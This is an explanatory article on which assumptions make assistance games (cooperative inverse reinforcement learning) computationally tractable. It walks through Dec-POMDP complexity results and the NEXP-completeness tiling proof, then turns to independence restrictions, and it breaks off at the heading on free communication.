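# Which assumptions about who knows what make assistance games computationally tractable

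## What is an assistance game, and what counts as solving one efficiently?

An assistance game is a mathematical model of two players, a human and a robot, working together towards a goal that only the human knows at the start. "Robot" here means any artificial assistant, with or without a body. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on what the human wants. The robot has to infer what she wants from her actions while also helping her.

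In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proposed the assistance game, then called CIRL, as a definition of the value alignment problem, which is how to give an autonomous system aims that serve the people around it. They wanted to improve on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward function from her actions, assuming she is doing as well as she can for herself. They saw two flaws in using this method for assistance. First, a robot that adopts the reward function of a person who wants coffee will try to get coffee for itself rather than for her. Second, a person who knows that a robot is learning from her often does better to show and explain than to make the coffee in the quickest way.

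Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that assistance games are exponentially easier to solve than cooperative games with private information in general. Ten years later, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, still described optimal play as intractable outside special cases. These claims are compatible because the first is relative to a much harder problem, and the second is about what a robot can compute while a person waits. We need some vocabulary from planning and complexity theory to identify which features make the game easier and how much difficulty remains.

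### Planning with full and partial sight

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of a single agent making a series of decisions whose outcomes depend partly on chance. At each step, the agent sees the state of the world, picks an action and receives a reward. The world then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The horizon is the number of steps. A policy is a rule that specifies the agent's action in every situation, and an optimal policy has the highest expected total reward.

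With a finite horizon, an optimal policy comes out of a calculation that runs backwards from the end. On the last step the best action in each state is the one with the highest expected immediate reward. One step earlier, the best action maximises the immediate reward plus the expected value of the state it leads to, and those values are already on the table. If k is the number of steps left and V₀ = 0, then

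Vₖ(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) · [R(s, a, s′) + Vₖ₋₁(s′)],

where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to s′, and R is the reward. For a horizon of h steps the whole calculation takes roughly h · |A| · |S|² operations, with |A| the number of actions and |S| the number of states. This method, dynamic programming, works because the state contains everything about the past that still matters.

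In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent no longer sees the state, but gets an observation that carries some information about it. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a human and a robot working in a kitchen. They are making either a sandwich (two units of bread, one of meat) or a tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat, two of tomatoes), and only the human knows which. If the human chooses ingredients by a fixed rule that depends only on her recipe and on what is already prepared, the robot faces a POMDP in which the recipe is the hidden part of the state.

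The robot can track what it has learned as a belief, which is a probability distribution over what is hidden, given what it has observed. Suppose the human always starts with a random unit from her recipe, and the robot initially considers a sandwich and a soup equally likely. The human starts with bread with probability 2/3 if she is making a sandwich and 1/4 if she is making soup. Seeing bread therefore raises the probability of a sandwich from 1/2 to 8/11, and seeing a tomato drops it to zero. In general, the robot updates its belief using Bayes' theorem. After action a and observation o, the new belief in state s′ is proportional to Σₛ b(s) · P(s, a, s′) · O(s, a, s′, o), where b is the old belief and O is the probability of the observation.

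A belief keeps all the information that matters for the decision, so an agent can plan over beliefs much as it would plan over states in an MDP. This is difficult because the number of possible beliefs can grow exponentially with the number of steps. With two possible observations per step, there are more than a billion observation sequences after thirty steps, and in the worst case each leads to a different belief.

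### Four classes of problem

Complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the length of the input. It uses yes-or-no questions, so a planning problem is rephrased to ask whether there is a policy whose expected reward is at least K. Finding the best policy is at least as hard as answering that question.

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, such as n² or n³ steps for an input of length n, rather than 2ⁿ. Finding the shortest route between two towns on a road map is one of them. NP is the class of problems where a "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. In the blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another.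 Anyone can check a proposed group with 44,850 look-ups, but finding such a group seems much harder. Whether P and NP are the same class was still an open question in December 2026.

Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reported that OpenAI had proved that 3-SAT, the standard NP problem of finding truth values that satisfy a logical formula, does not need time exponential in the number of variables. The result, from that autumn, overturned a widely held belief about NP, but the new algorithm is still far slower than polynomial. Calling a problem NP-hard therefore still means that no polynomial-time method is known for it, but no longer justifies the stronger claim that solving it requires exponential time.

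PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. In one such problem, two players take turns setting the variables of a logical formula to true or false, and the computer must decide whether the first player can force the formula to come out true. It can try the lines of play one at a time, reusing the same memory, though it may have to try exponentially many.

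NEXP is the exponential-time counterpart of NP. Every "yes" answer to a problem in NEXP has a proof that a computer can check in time exponential in the length of the input, and the proof itself may be exponentially long. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues use a tiling problem in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*. Given a set of tile types, rules about which types may lie next to or above one another, and the width n of a square board, the problem is to decide whether tiles can cover the board without breaking a rule. The proof of a "yes" is the finished board, which can be far larger than the input. A width of 10³⁰ takes only 31 digits to write down, but that board has 10⁶⁰ squares.

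P lies inside NP, NP inside PSPACE, and PSPACE inside NEXP. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class translates efficiently into it, which makes it one of the hardest in the class. Mathematicians have proved that P and NEXP differ, so a NEXP-complete problem has no polynomial-time algorithm. Nobody has proved that P and PSPACE differ, so a PSPACE-complete problem could have one, but only if the two classes are equal, which hardly anyone expects.

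*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) places the planning problems on this scale. Finite-horizon MDPs can be solved in polynomial time by dynamic programming. The problem becomes PSPACE-complete when states are partially observed, but it is easier, NP-complete, when the agent observes nothing at all. Without observations, a policy is just a list of actions, short enough to write down and check. An agent with partial observations has to plan a response to every possible sequence of them, so its plan branches at each step.

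They also found that even with unlimited computing beforehand, there is most likely no way to store an optimal POMDP policy so that an agent can use it to choose actions with polynomial time and memory. Doing the heavy computation at the factory would therefore probably not let a robot assistant act optimally within those limits.

### The game itself

Malik and colleagues' kitchen example is no longer a POMDP of this simple kind once the human reasons about the robot. If she picks up a tomato to show the robot what she wants, her behaviour depends on the robot's belief and on what the robot would do next, so no fixed rule describes it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues distinguish their model on this point from an earlier one by Fern and colleagues (2014), which treated the human as part of the robot's environment. In an assistance game she is a second decision-maker, so she has a reason to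 teach the robot.

Formally, the game is a tuple M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩:

- S is the set of world states.
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the actions open to the human and to the robot.
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) is the probability of moving to state s′ when the players take actions aᴴ and aᴿ in state s.
- Θ is the set of possible preference parameters. One of them, θ, fixes the human's reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ).
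- P₀(s₀, θ) is the probability distribution over the starting state and the preference parameter.
- γ, between 0 and 1, is a discount factor that shrinks later rewards.

The game begins with a random draw of s₀ and θ from P₀. Only the human sees θ. At every step, both players see the current state and choose their actions simultaneously. Each then sees the other's action, both receive the reward, and the next state follows according to T.

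The robot receives the reward but does not observe it. Its policy πᴿ takes the history of states and actions as input, but not past rewards. If it did take them, a single reward might reveal θ. The human's policy πᴴ takes the same history plus θ. In symbols, πᴿ : [Aᴴ × Aᴿ × S]* → Aᴿ and πᴴ : [Aᴴ × Aᴿ × S]* × Θ → Aᴴ, where the star denotes a sequence of any length.

An optimal policy pair (πᴴ, πᴿ) maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards, E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ)]. The expectation is over θ as well as chance events in the world, so an optimal pair can serve some preferences badly if it serves others well enough. Solving the game means computing such a pair. Without further structure, this would require solving a Dec-POMDP, the general problem of several agents who share a reward and act on separate observations, which is NEXP-complete, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that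 an assistance game reduces to a POMDP.

One of their examples illustrates the tuple. A human and a robot make paperclips and staples, and θ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the human puts on paperclips. The human goes first and makes two items in any mix. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. The reward for p paperclips and q staples is θp + (1 − θ)q. The definition calls for simultaneous moves, but turn-taking fits it because the robot's action has no effect on the first step and the human's has none on the second.

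Later work has adjusted the details. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac keep the tuple but let the robot see the human's action at each step before choosing its own. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game of many short rounds in which θ can change between rounds and the assistant does learn each round's reward.

### Seven assumptions about knowledge

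The definition contains many assumptions about who knows what, some in the tuple and some in the notion of an optimal pair.

1. Human and robot share one reward function. The robot has no interests of its own, and neither player can gain by misleading the other.
2. The preference parameter θ stays the same throughout the game, and only the human knows it. She knows it exactly, from the first step.
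3. Both players see the full state of the world at every step.
4. Both players see every action that either of them takes.
5. Both players start from the same prior P₀, and each knows that the other does. They also both know the rest of the tuple, including how rewards depend on θ.
6. The players agree on a joint policy before the human learns θ, and both keep to it. The robot therefore knows what the human would do under each possible θ, and can interpret her actions accordingly.
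7. There is one human.

Some of these assumptions are nearly true in a small kitchen but far from true elsewhere. Assumption 3, for example, fails as soon as the human and the robot are in different rooms. Assumption 5 matters more than it seems to because, as Lazarski and Fernández Fisac point out, a prior known to both players allows either to calculate the robot's belief under a given human policy. On assumption 6, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that computing the policy pair centrally requires someone to program both players, which they called clearly infeasible in reality. They left for future work the question of how two independent players arrive at matching policies. They also mentioned groups of humans with competing objectives as a possible extension, which would drop assumption 7 and make assumption 1 harder to keep, since no single reward could then be everyone's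 own.

### The size of the input

Whether an algorithm runs in polynomial time depends on how its input is written. The input for an assistance game conventionally lists every state, every action and every element of Θ, with tables of the probabilities and rewards. An algorithm solves the game efficiently if it finds an optimal policy pair in time polynomial in the size of those tables. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure their algorithms this way, by the number of preferences, human actions and assistant actions. A continuous Θ, such as the interval from 0 to 1 in the paperclip game, needs rounding first. Rounding that interval to hundredths gives 101 elements.

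The horizon also needs a limit, and by convention it grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the tables. Bernstein and colleagues are stricter and keep it below the number of states. Without such a limit, a horizon of 10³⁰ steps would add only 31 digits to the input, but no computer could play the game through. Compressed descriptions of the world cause a similar problem. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* reports that when the description is very succinct, computing an optimal policy provably takes more than polynomial time in the length of the description.

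When θ is a vector of feature weights, the size of Θ grows exponentially with the number of features. With ten possible weights per feature, the three-feature version of a navigation task that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested would have 1,000 elements in Θ, and the ten-feature version would have ten billion. Listing Θ in the input is therefore a lenient convention, because it counts an algorithm as efficient when its running time is polynomial in |Θ|, even though that time is exponential in the number of features.

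### Six dishes and three kits

Even the smallest games contain most of the difficulty. Suppose a human wants one of six equally likely dishes, numbered 1 to 6. She cannot name the dish, a restriction that Malik and colleagues also impose in their kitchen example to mimic the trouble people have in specifying what they want. She can only place either a spoon or a fork on the counter, and neither affects the cooking. The robot sees the object and prepares one of three ingredient kits. Kit A serves dishes 1 to 3, kit B serves dishes 4 to 6, and kit C serves dishes 2 to 5. Both players receive a reward of 1 if the kit serves the dish she wants, and 0 otherwise.

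In the definition's terms, Θ is the set of six dishes, Aᴴ is {spoon, fork}, Aᴿ is {A, B, C}, and P₀ gives each dish a probability of 1/6. The game lasts two steps. The human acts only in the first, and the robot only in the second. One round of the game that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study has the same form.

Before the human puts anything on the counter, the robot assigns probability 1/6 to each dish. Kit C would then succeed with probability 2/3, and kits A and B with probability 1/2 each. What the robot should believe after seeing a spoon depends on which dishes would lead the human to put one down. That is determined by the policy the two have agreed on under assumption 6, not by anything in the tuple.

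A policy for the human assigns one of two objects to each of the six dishes, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible policies. A policy for the robot assigns one of three kits to each object, so there are 3² = 9. A computer can try all 576 pairs of policies in an instant. With sixty dishes, the tables would be only about ten times as long, but there would be around 10¹⁹ pairs.

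## Why is cooperation with private observations so hard in general?

In the kitchen with six dishes, the human has one private fact and the robot has none. In the general model of cooperation, every player can learn new private facts at every step. Planning in that model is in a much higher complexity class than planning for a single agent, and the proof shows which kind of private information makes it harder.

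### A model in which everyone sees something different

The general model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. For two agents it consists of:

- a set S of states, with a known starting state;
- the actions A₁ and A₂ open to each agent;
- the probability P(s, a₁, a₂, s′) that the actions a₁ and a₂ lead from state s to state s′;
- a single reward R(s, a₁, a₂, s′), which both agents receive;
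- the observations Ω₁ and Ω₂ that each agent can make;
- the probability O(s, a₁, a₂, s′, o₁, o₂) that agent 1 then observes o₁ and agent 2 observes o₂;
- a horizon of h steps.

At each step the agents act simultaneously, the state changes, and each agent gets its own observation without seeing the other's. A local policy maps an agent's sequence of observations so far to its next action. A joint policy is a pair of local policies, and solving the Dec-POMDP means finding the pair with the highest expected total reward. Any messages between the agents must appear in the model as actions and observations.

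Only the acting is decentralised. One planner can work out both policies in advance and hand them to the agents, as *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek, Spaan and colleagues, 2014) explains. This matches assumption 6 of the assistance game, so the hardness described below does not come from agents failing to agree on a plan.

An assistance game is a Dec-POMDP whose state is the pair (s, θ). The human observes both s and θ, the robot observes only s, and each observes the other's last action. Any method that solves all Dec-POMDPs would also solve assistance games.

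### Why a belief about the state no longer suffices

In a standard test problem called Dec-Tiger, two agents face two doors. A tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, and treasure is behind the other. Each agent can open a door or listen, and listening indicates the wrong door 15% of the time. If either agent opens a door, the tiger and treasure are randomly placed again and both agents hear a sound chosen at random, so an agent who was listening cannot tell that the other opened a door.

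Suppose both agents listen, and agent 1 hears the tiger on the left. Agent 1 should now believe with 85% probability that the tiger is there. It listens again and hears "left" again. If agent 2 also listened the second time, the probability rises to 97%. If agent 2 instead opened a door, the doors have been reset and the probability is 50%.

Agent 1 cannot see which of these happened, so it has to reason about what agent 2 heard. The chance that agent 2's first observation was also "left" is 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5%. If agent 2's policy is to open the right-hand door after hearing "left" and to listen again otherwise, agent 1 should assign a probability of 59% to the tiger being on the left. After the same two sounds, that probability should be 97% or 59%, depending on agent 2's policy.

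This breaks the method that works for POMDPs. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Amato and colleagues, 2014) notes that it is not clear how to define a belief state when each agent is uncertain about the others' observations and beliefs. *Formal Models and Algorithms for Decentralized Control of Multiple Agents* (Seuken and Zilberstein, 2005) describes one substitute, a probability distribution over pairs of a state and a policy that the other agent might follow from then on. Such a belief can be enormous because there are so many policies. Another approach gives each agent a belief about the other's belief, which may itself include a belief about the first agent's belief, and so on.

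The problem is simpler if one agent's policy is held fixed, because the other agent then faces an ordinary POMDP with its partner as part of the environment. One shortcut is therefore to improve one policy, then the other, and repeat until neither improves. Seuken and Zilberstein report that such an algorithm handled the tiger problem up to a horizon of seven, whereas exact methods stopped at four. But it can get stuck at a pair of policies that neither agent can improve alone, even when a better pair exists.

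In the six-dish example, if the human always puts down a spoon, the robot's best response is always to prepare kit C, which succeeds with probability 2/3. If the robot always prepares kit C, the human gains nothing by changing what she puts down. Neither can improve alone, but they would succeed every time if she put down a spoon for dishes 1 to 3 and a fork for dishes 4 to 6, and the robot prepared kit A when it saw a spoon and kit B when it saw a fork.

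### Counting policies

A local policy is a tree. It starts with one action, and each possible observation leads to a branch with its own action. With two observations and a horizon of four, the tree has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 decision points. If there are two actions, each agent has 2¹⁵ policies, and two agents have 2³⁰ pairs of policies. In general, an agent with |A| actions, |Ω| observations and a horizon of h has |A|ᵏ policies, where k = (|Ω|ʰ − 1)/(|Ω| − 1).

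| Horizon | Decision points per agent | Policies per agent | Pairs of policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 64 |
| 3 | 7 | 128 | 16,384 |
| 4 | 15 | 32,768 | about 1.1 billion |
| 5 | 31 | about 2.1 billion | about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| 6 | 63 | about 9.2 × 10¹⁸ | about 8.5 × 10³⁷ |

A computer that evaluated a billion pairs per second would need about one second for horizon four, 146 years for horizon five and more than 10²¹ years for horizon six.

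These numbers don't fully explain the difficulty, because a single agent with the same tree also has 32,768 policies at horizon four. But the single agent can make each decision separately, because its best action after hearing "left, left" does not depend on what it would have done after "left, right". Dynamic programming can therefore work through the tree from the last step to the first.

With two agents, each agent's best decision depends on the other's. After hearing "left", agent 1 does not know whether agent 2 heard "left" or "right", so its best action depends on what agent 2 would do in each case. Agent 2's best action in each case depends in turn on what agent 1 would do after "left" and after "right".

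Exact algorithms can still avoid much of the search. Seuken and Zilberstein report that one such algorithm solved the tiger problem at horizon four by evaluating about 344 million pairs of policies, instead of the 2 × 10¹⁴ that brute force would need. They argued that this kind of search could extend the solvable horizon by at most one step over brute force. Oliehoek and colleagues later did much better on many problems, partly by grouping cases without losing optimality. So a particular Dec-POMDP may be far easier than the count suggests, though no method can be fast on all of them.

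### The theorem

Bernstein and colleagues proved in the 2000 conference version of their paper that Dec-POMDPs are NEXP-complete for any fixed number of two or more agents if the horizon is smaller than the number of states. Without that limit, the problem is still NEXP-hard but may not be in NEXP. With an infinite horizon, it is undecidable under several standard criteria, as is the single-agent POMDP.

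The paper also covers decentralised Markov decision processes (Dec-MDPs), which are Dec-POMDPs in which the agents' combined observations always determine the state. Allen and Zilberstein's *Complexity of Decentralized Control* stresses that even then, any single agent need not know the state. Bernstein and colleagues' 2000 version proved NEXP-completeness for Dec-MDPs with three or more agents and left the two-agent case open. Their 2002 journal version settled that case, so the result holds for both models with as few as two agents. The theorem is about the general problem. Some restricted classes of Dec-POMDP are easier, and games between competing teams can be harder still.

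The easier half of the proof shows that the problem belongs to NEXP. A computer can check a "yes" answer if it is given the joint policy. Written out as a table, the policy has an entry for every sequence of observations, and because the horizon is smaller than the number of states, the table is at most exponentially long. With both policies fixed, the computer can go through every possible pair of observation sequences, add up the expected reward and compare it with the threshold K. If the horizon were exponential in the size of the input, the table could be doubly exponential and this check would take too long.

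### Two witnesses in separate rooms

The harder half of the proof is to show that every problem in NEXP can be translated into a Dec-POMDP. Translating the tiling problem for a board of width n is enough, because that problem is NEXP-complete. In the version used here, the input also specifies which tile type must go in the upper left corner.

The 2000 proof turns such a puzzle into a game that resembles the questioning of two witnesses in separate rooms:

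1. The game draws two squares of the board at random, one binary digit at a time. Agent 1 sees only the digits of the first square, and agent 2 sees only those of the second. Neither can do anything but wait.
2. Each agent names a tile type for its own square.
3. Both agents receive a reward of 0 if their answers pass every check, and −1 otherwise. If the squares are the same, the types must match. If the first square is the corner, agent 1 must name the corner type. If the second square lies directly to the right of the first or directly below it, the rules must allow the two types in that position.

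The agents can achieve an expected reward of 0 exactly when the puzzle has a solution. If it has one, they can agree on it beforehand, look up their squares and always score 0. Conversely, suppose a joint policy has an expected reward of 0. No reward is positive, so the agents must pass the check for every pair of squares the game could draw. Each agent's policy assigns a tile type to every square on the board, so it is a tiling. The check for identical squares ensures that the two tilings are the same, and the other checks ensure that this tiling obeys the rules, so it solves the puzzle.

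The translation must also be efficient, so the game cannot have a separate state for every pair of squares. Its state records only the latest digit, the number of digits drawn so far, and a running check of whether the squares are equal, adjacent or in the corner. This check takes little memory. For example, when a binary number increases by one, the 1s at its lower end become 0s, the next 0 becomes a 1, and the remaining digits stay the same, as when 011 becomes 100. The game can therefore test whether one column is next to another by tracking only how far the digits have followed this pattern.

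A board with n = 2¹⁰⁰ has about 10⁶⁰ squares, but drawing the two squares takes only 400 steps. Only the agents' memories store the full positions.

### Why neither agent may learn the other's question

A two-by-two board shows what would go wrong. Suppose there are two tile types, 0 and 1, the corner must be 0, and the only pair allowed, in either direction, is a 0 followed by a 1. This puzzle has no solution, because the squares to the right of the corner and below it must both be 1, and no tile can follow a 1 in the fourth square. Agents in separate rooms must fail on at least one of the 16 equally likely pairs of squares, so their expected reward is at most −1/16.

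If agent 2 could see both squares, the agents could pass every check even though the puzzle has no solution. Agent 1 would always answer 0, and agent 2 would answer 0 if the squares are the same and 1 if they are different. This works because agent 2 can adapt its answer to agent 1's question, so the answers no longer have to come from a single tiling.

In this game, neither agent sees whether the two squares are equal or adjacent, although the state contains that information. The hardness doesn't depend on facts hidden from everyone, because the problem remains hard in a Dec-MDP, where the agents' combined observations determine the state. Proving this took more care. For three agents, Bernstein and colleagues simply added an agent who sees everything and can do nothing. For two agents, the game has to reveal how the squares are related, but revealing it too early would let the agents cheat.

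Bernstein and colleagues solved this in 2002 by changing the order of events. The agents name their tile types first. They then repeat the digits of their squares, and the game uses these digits to compute how the squares are related. Both agents can see this computation. To prevent lying, the game stores one randomly chosen digit of each agent's square and gives a negative reward if the agent repeats it wrongly. Only the other agent sees which digit was chosen, so an agent has to repeat every digit correctly to be sure of avoiding the penalty.

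Each agent therefore learns one digit of the other's square before it answers. The proof still works because adjacent squares always have some digit in common. If the digit an agent sees matches its own, the other agent may have the same square or a neighbouring one, so the first agent has to give an answer that works in either case.

### Hardness that does not depend on P and NP

Dec-POMDPs are NEXP-hard, and P and NEXP are known to differ, so no algorithm can solve every Dec-POMDP in polynomial time, even if P equals NP. NP-hardness alone would rule out such an algorithm only if P and NP differ. If P did equal NP, NEXP would equal EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time, so Dec-POMDPs would be solvable in exponential time.

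If EXP and NEXP differ, as most complexity theorists believe, Dec-POMDPs need more than exponential time in the worst case. The 2000 paper said that they most likely need doubly exponential time. EXP ≠ NEXP is not enough to support that, and claims this specific about running time look less secure since the 2026 result on 3-SAT.

The theorem also limits any attempt to turn a Dec-POMDP into a single-agent problem. POMDPs with a short horizon are in PSPACE, so an efficient translation from Dec-POMDPs to such POMDPs would make PSPACE equal to NEXP. Inefficient translations do exist. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes an exact one, in which a single planner faces an MDP whose states are "occupancy states", probability distributions over the state of the world together with everything the agents might have observed. The problem remains hard because these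 new states are so large.

### Settling for a good plan

A nearly optimal plan might be easier to find than an optimal one. The tiling game of 2000, in its original form, does not show whether this is true, because two random squares on a huge board almost never coincide or touch. With n = 2¹⁰⁰, even agents who answer carelessly lose less than 10⁻⁵⁹ on average, so every joint policy is nearly optimal.

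Raising the penalty to n⁴ changes this and adds little to the input, because the number has only about 120 digits. There are n⁴ equally likely pairs of squares, so agents facing an unsolvable puzzle would lose at least 1 point on average. Anyone who could calculate the best expected reward to within a third of a point could tell whether the puzzle had a solution.

Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein (2003), in *The Complexity of Multiagent Systems*, approached the question through interactive proofs, in which a verifier with limited computing time questions several provers who have unlimited computing power but cannot talk to one another. Complexity theorists had already shown that, with two provers, such a verifier can check the answers to exactly the problems in NEXP. Rabinovich and colleagues modelled teams of agents as provers and concluded that the problem remains hard even when an approximate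 solution is enough.

Oliehoek and colleagues state the error condition as "absolutely bounded error", which means that the value of the joint policy must be within a given amount ε of the optimum. Meeting this condition is again NEXP-complete, and Seuken and Zilberstein add that it is NEXP-hard even for Dec-MDPs. Because ε is an amount of reward and not a percentage, how strict the condition is depends on the scale of the rewards. If ε exceeds the difference in value between the best and worst policies, every policy meets the condition.

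If EXP and NEXP differ, no exponential-time method can guarantee a given absolute error on every Dec-POMDP. Oliehoek and colleagues point out that, as a result, the approximate methods that worked on large problems had no quality guarantees, so it was hard to know how good their solutions were.

### What the proof uses

In the tiling game of 2000, the agents want the same thing and have agreed on a plan. Nothing they do affects the world until the last step, when each makes a single choice. The game is still hard because each agent gets a private question that the other does not learn in time to use.

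Both questions are necessary for this hardness result. Suppose agent 1 still sees a square but agent 2 sees nothing. Agent 2's policy is then a single tile type, and a computer can try them all. For each one, agent 1 can choose its best answer on every square separately, because agent 2 no longer has a tiling that agent 1's answers must match. The robot in an assistance game is in agent 2's position. It sees states and actions, but the human sees all of them too, so none of the robot's observations can serve as a private question.

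## Do independence or free communication make the general problem easier?

Dec-POMDPs are hard in general because each agent acts on a growing history of private observations. Researchers have therefore looked for restricted versions that are easier to solve. Some prevent each agent from affecting what the other sees or does, while others let the agents share their observations. Either approach can reduce the complexity from NEXP to P, but preventing the agents from affecting each other also rules out most of what an assistant is for.

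### Agents that cannot affect each other

Goldman and Zilberstein (2004), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, use the example of two rovers on a grid that want to meet as soon as possible. Each rover knows its own coordinates but cannot see the other, and it sometimes stays where it is when it tries to move. The state of the world is a pair (s₁, s₂), with one location per rover. The problem has independent transitions if each rover's next location depends only on its own location and action:

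P(s₁′, s₂′ | s₁, s₂, a₁, a₂) = P₁(s₁′ | s₁, a₁) · P₂(s₂′ | s₂, a₂).

A problem with two rovers has independent observations if what each rover sees depends only on its own locations and action. The rovers still have to coordinate, because the reward depends on where both of them are.

This problem is a Dec-MDP because the two sets of coordinates together give the full state. Goldman and Zilberstein proved that Dec-MDPs with independent transitions and observations are NP-complete. They are easier than general Dec-MDPs because the agents need little memory. In the tiger problem, agent 1 has to remember past sounds because they are evidence about what agent 2 heard. Here, rover 1 can estimate where rover 2 is from rover 2's policy and the time, and nothing rover 1 observes changes that estimate. Its best action therefore depends only on its current location and the time.

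A policy is then a table with one entry per location and time step. On a ten-by-ten grid with a horizon of 20, that is 2,000 entries. A policy that depended on the whole history would need more than a million, even if each move had only two possible outcomes. The problem is in NP because the two tables are short and a computer can check them in polynomial time. The tiling game does not fit this class because its agents have to remember squares that the state doesn't record. If each agent's local state had to contain its square, a board with 10⁶⁰ squares would need an input at least that long.

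*Solving Transition Independent Decentralized Markov Decision Processes* (Becker, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2004) shows that the problem is still NP-hard. The proof starts from a team problem with a single decision. Each of two agents sees a random number between 1 and N and picks one of M actions, and the cost depends on both numbers and both actions. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis had already shown that finding the lowest-cost pair of policies is NP-complete. The agents have private questions here too, but the input has to list every possible question, so the number of questions cannot be exponential in the size of the input.

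The result also requires the agents' combined observations to determine the full state. Goldman and Zilberstein left open whether independent transitions and observations help at all without this condition, for example when the rovers' movements are affected by terrain that neither can sense.

Becker and colleagues developed an algorithm for problems of this kind. In their main example, rovers explore neighbouring regions of Mars and can both collect data at sites on the border. Each rover has its own reward for the data it collects, and the team receives a bonus or penalty cₖ if both visit shared site k. If the second visit to a site is worth only half as much as the first, cₖ is minus half the value of one visit. With two rovers, the value of a joint policy is

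V₁(π₁) + V₂(π₂) + Σₖ cₖ · p₁ₖ · p₂ₖ,

where pᵢₖ is the probability that rover i collects data at site k under its policy πᵢ. The two probabilities simply multiply because the rovers cannot influence each other.

The list of probabilities p₂ₖ is therefore all that rover 1 needs to know about rover 2's policy. Given that list, rover 1 faces an ordinary MDP in which collecting data at site k earns an extra cₖ · p₂ₖ. The value of each policy for rover 1 is linear in these probabilities, and the algorithm uses this to find a finite set of policies that contains a best response to every possible list. It then computes rover 2's best response to each policy in the set and keeps the best pair. This pair is globally optimal, whereas improving the two policies in turn can end at a pair that is only locally optimal.

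The set can be large, however. *Scaling Up Decentralized MDPs Through Heuristic Search* (2012) notes that keeping every candidate policy takes a lot of time and memory, which led later researchers to reformulate the problem.

If the rewards are also independent, for example because the team's reward is the sum of the rovers' own rewards, the problem splits into one MDP per rover, each solvable in polynomial time.

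Giving the agents a goal can also simplify the problem, but only if they are independent. In Goldman and Zilberstein's goal-oriented problems, every action has a cost, and the agents receive a reward at the end if they have reached a goal state. Without independence, the problem is still NEXP-complete, because the tiling game can be written in this form by having the agents reach a goal state exactly when their answers pass every check.

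With independent transitions and observations, a single goal and the same penalty for every action, each rover can take the quickest route to its own part of the goal, which can be found in polynomial time. If there are several possible meeting points and neither rover would ever gain by switching to another one partway, a planner can use the same method to find the best routes to each point, then choose the point with the highest value.

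### Small interactions

Allen and Zilberstein proved that the problem is again NEXP-complete when agents have independent rewards but can still affect each other's states and observations. The agents remain linked because one can change the state in which the other earns its reward.

They found the same for much weaker interactions. In one model, each agent sees its own part of the state exactly and has its own reward, but some of its actions depend on whether the other agent has already done something. For instance, one agent may be unable to finish a task until the other has completed an earlier step. An agent finds out whether the other has done its part only by trying the dependent action.

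This problem is NEXP-complete if the number of such dependencies can grow in proportion to the number of states. It is in NP if the number grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of states. Becker and colleagues' algorithm also works here, taking time exponential in the number of dependencies.

In another model, agents can affect each other only by changing which actions are available. Allen and Zilberstein's example is two people who ignore each other but share a rowboat for crossing a stream. If one rows across, the other no longer can. Such planning problems are also NEXP-complete. The proof records each agent's actions in the other's part of the state, so the rewards stay separate but the agents must still give matching answers to the tiling puzzle.

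These are worst-case results, so particular instances can still be easy, such as planning for two people and one rowboat. Allen and Zilberstein point out that specialised methods solve some interesting instances in reasonable time. The results do mean that separate rewards and few kinds of interaction do not guarantee an efficient algorithm.

### A door and a spoon

Suppose a robot opens a door for a human whose hands are full. Whether she is in the next room one step later depends on the robot's action, so the transitions are not independent. Goldman and Zilberstein give a similar example of two rovers pushing the same obstacle from opposite sides.

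The door fits Allen and Zilberstein's model of dependencies better, because opening it enables the human's next action. A household with one such door and otherwise separate chores would have a single dependency, putting it at the easy end of the range. But a robot that also hands over tools, clears the table and fetches ingredients adds a dependency with almost every useful action.

Independent observations are an even worse fit, because they prevent the robot from learning what the human wants. Becker and colleagues explain that if one rover leaves a marker on a rock, the other must not be able to detect it. Under the same rule, the robot in the six-dish kitchen could not see whether the human had put down a spoon or a fork, so it could do no better than prepare kit C every time. In general, if nothing the robot sees depends on the human's preferences or actions, its belief about θ stays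 at the prior.

The polynomial-time result for a single goal doesn't help much either. Many assistance tasks have a goal, such as getting a meal on the table, but the robot's main problem is that it doesn't know which goal the human has.

Independence limits the problem to cases such as a human and a robot running errands in different shops on a plan made in advance. They can still divide the work well, but the robot cannot respond to anything the human does.

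### Telling each other everything

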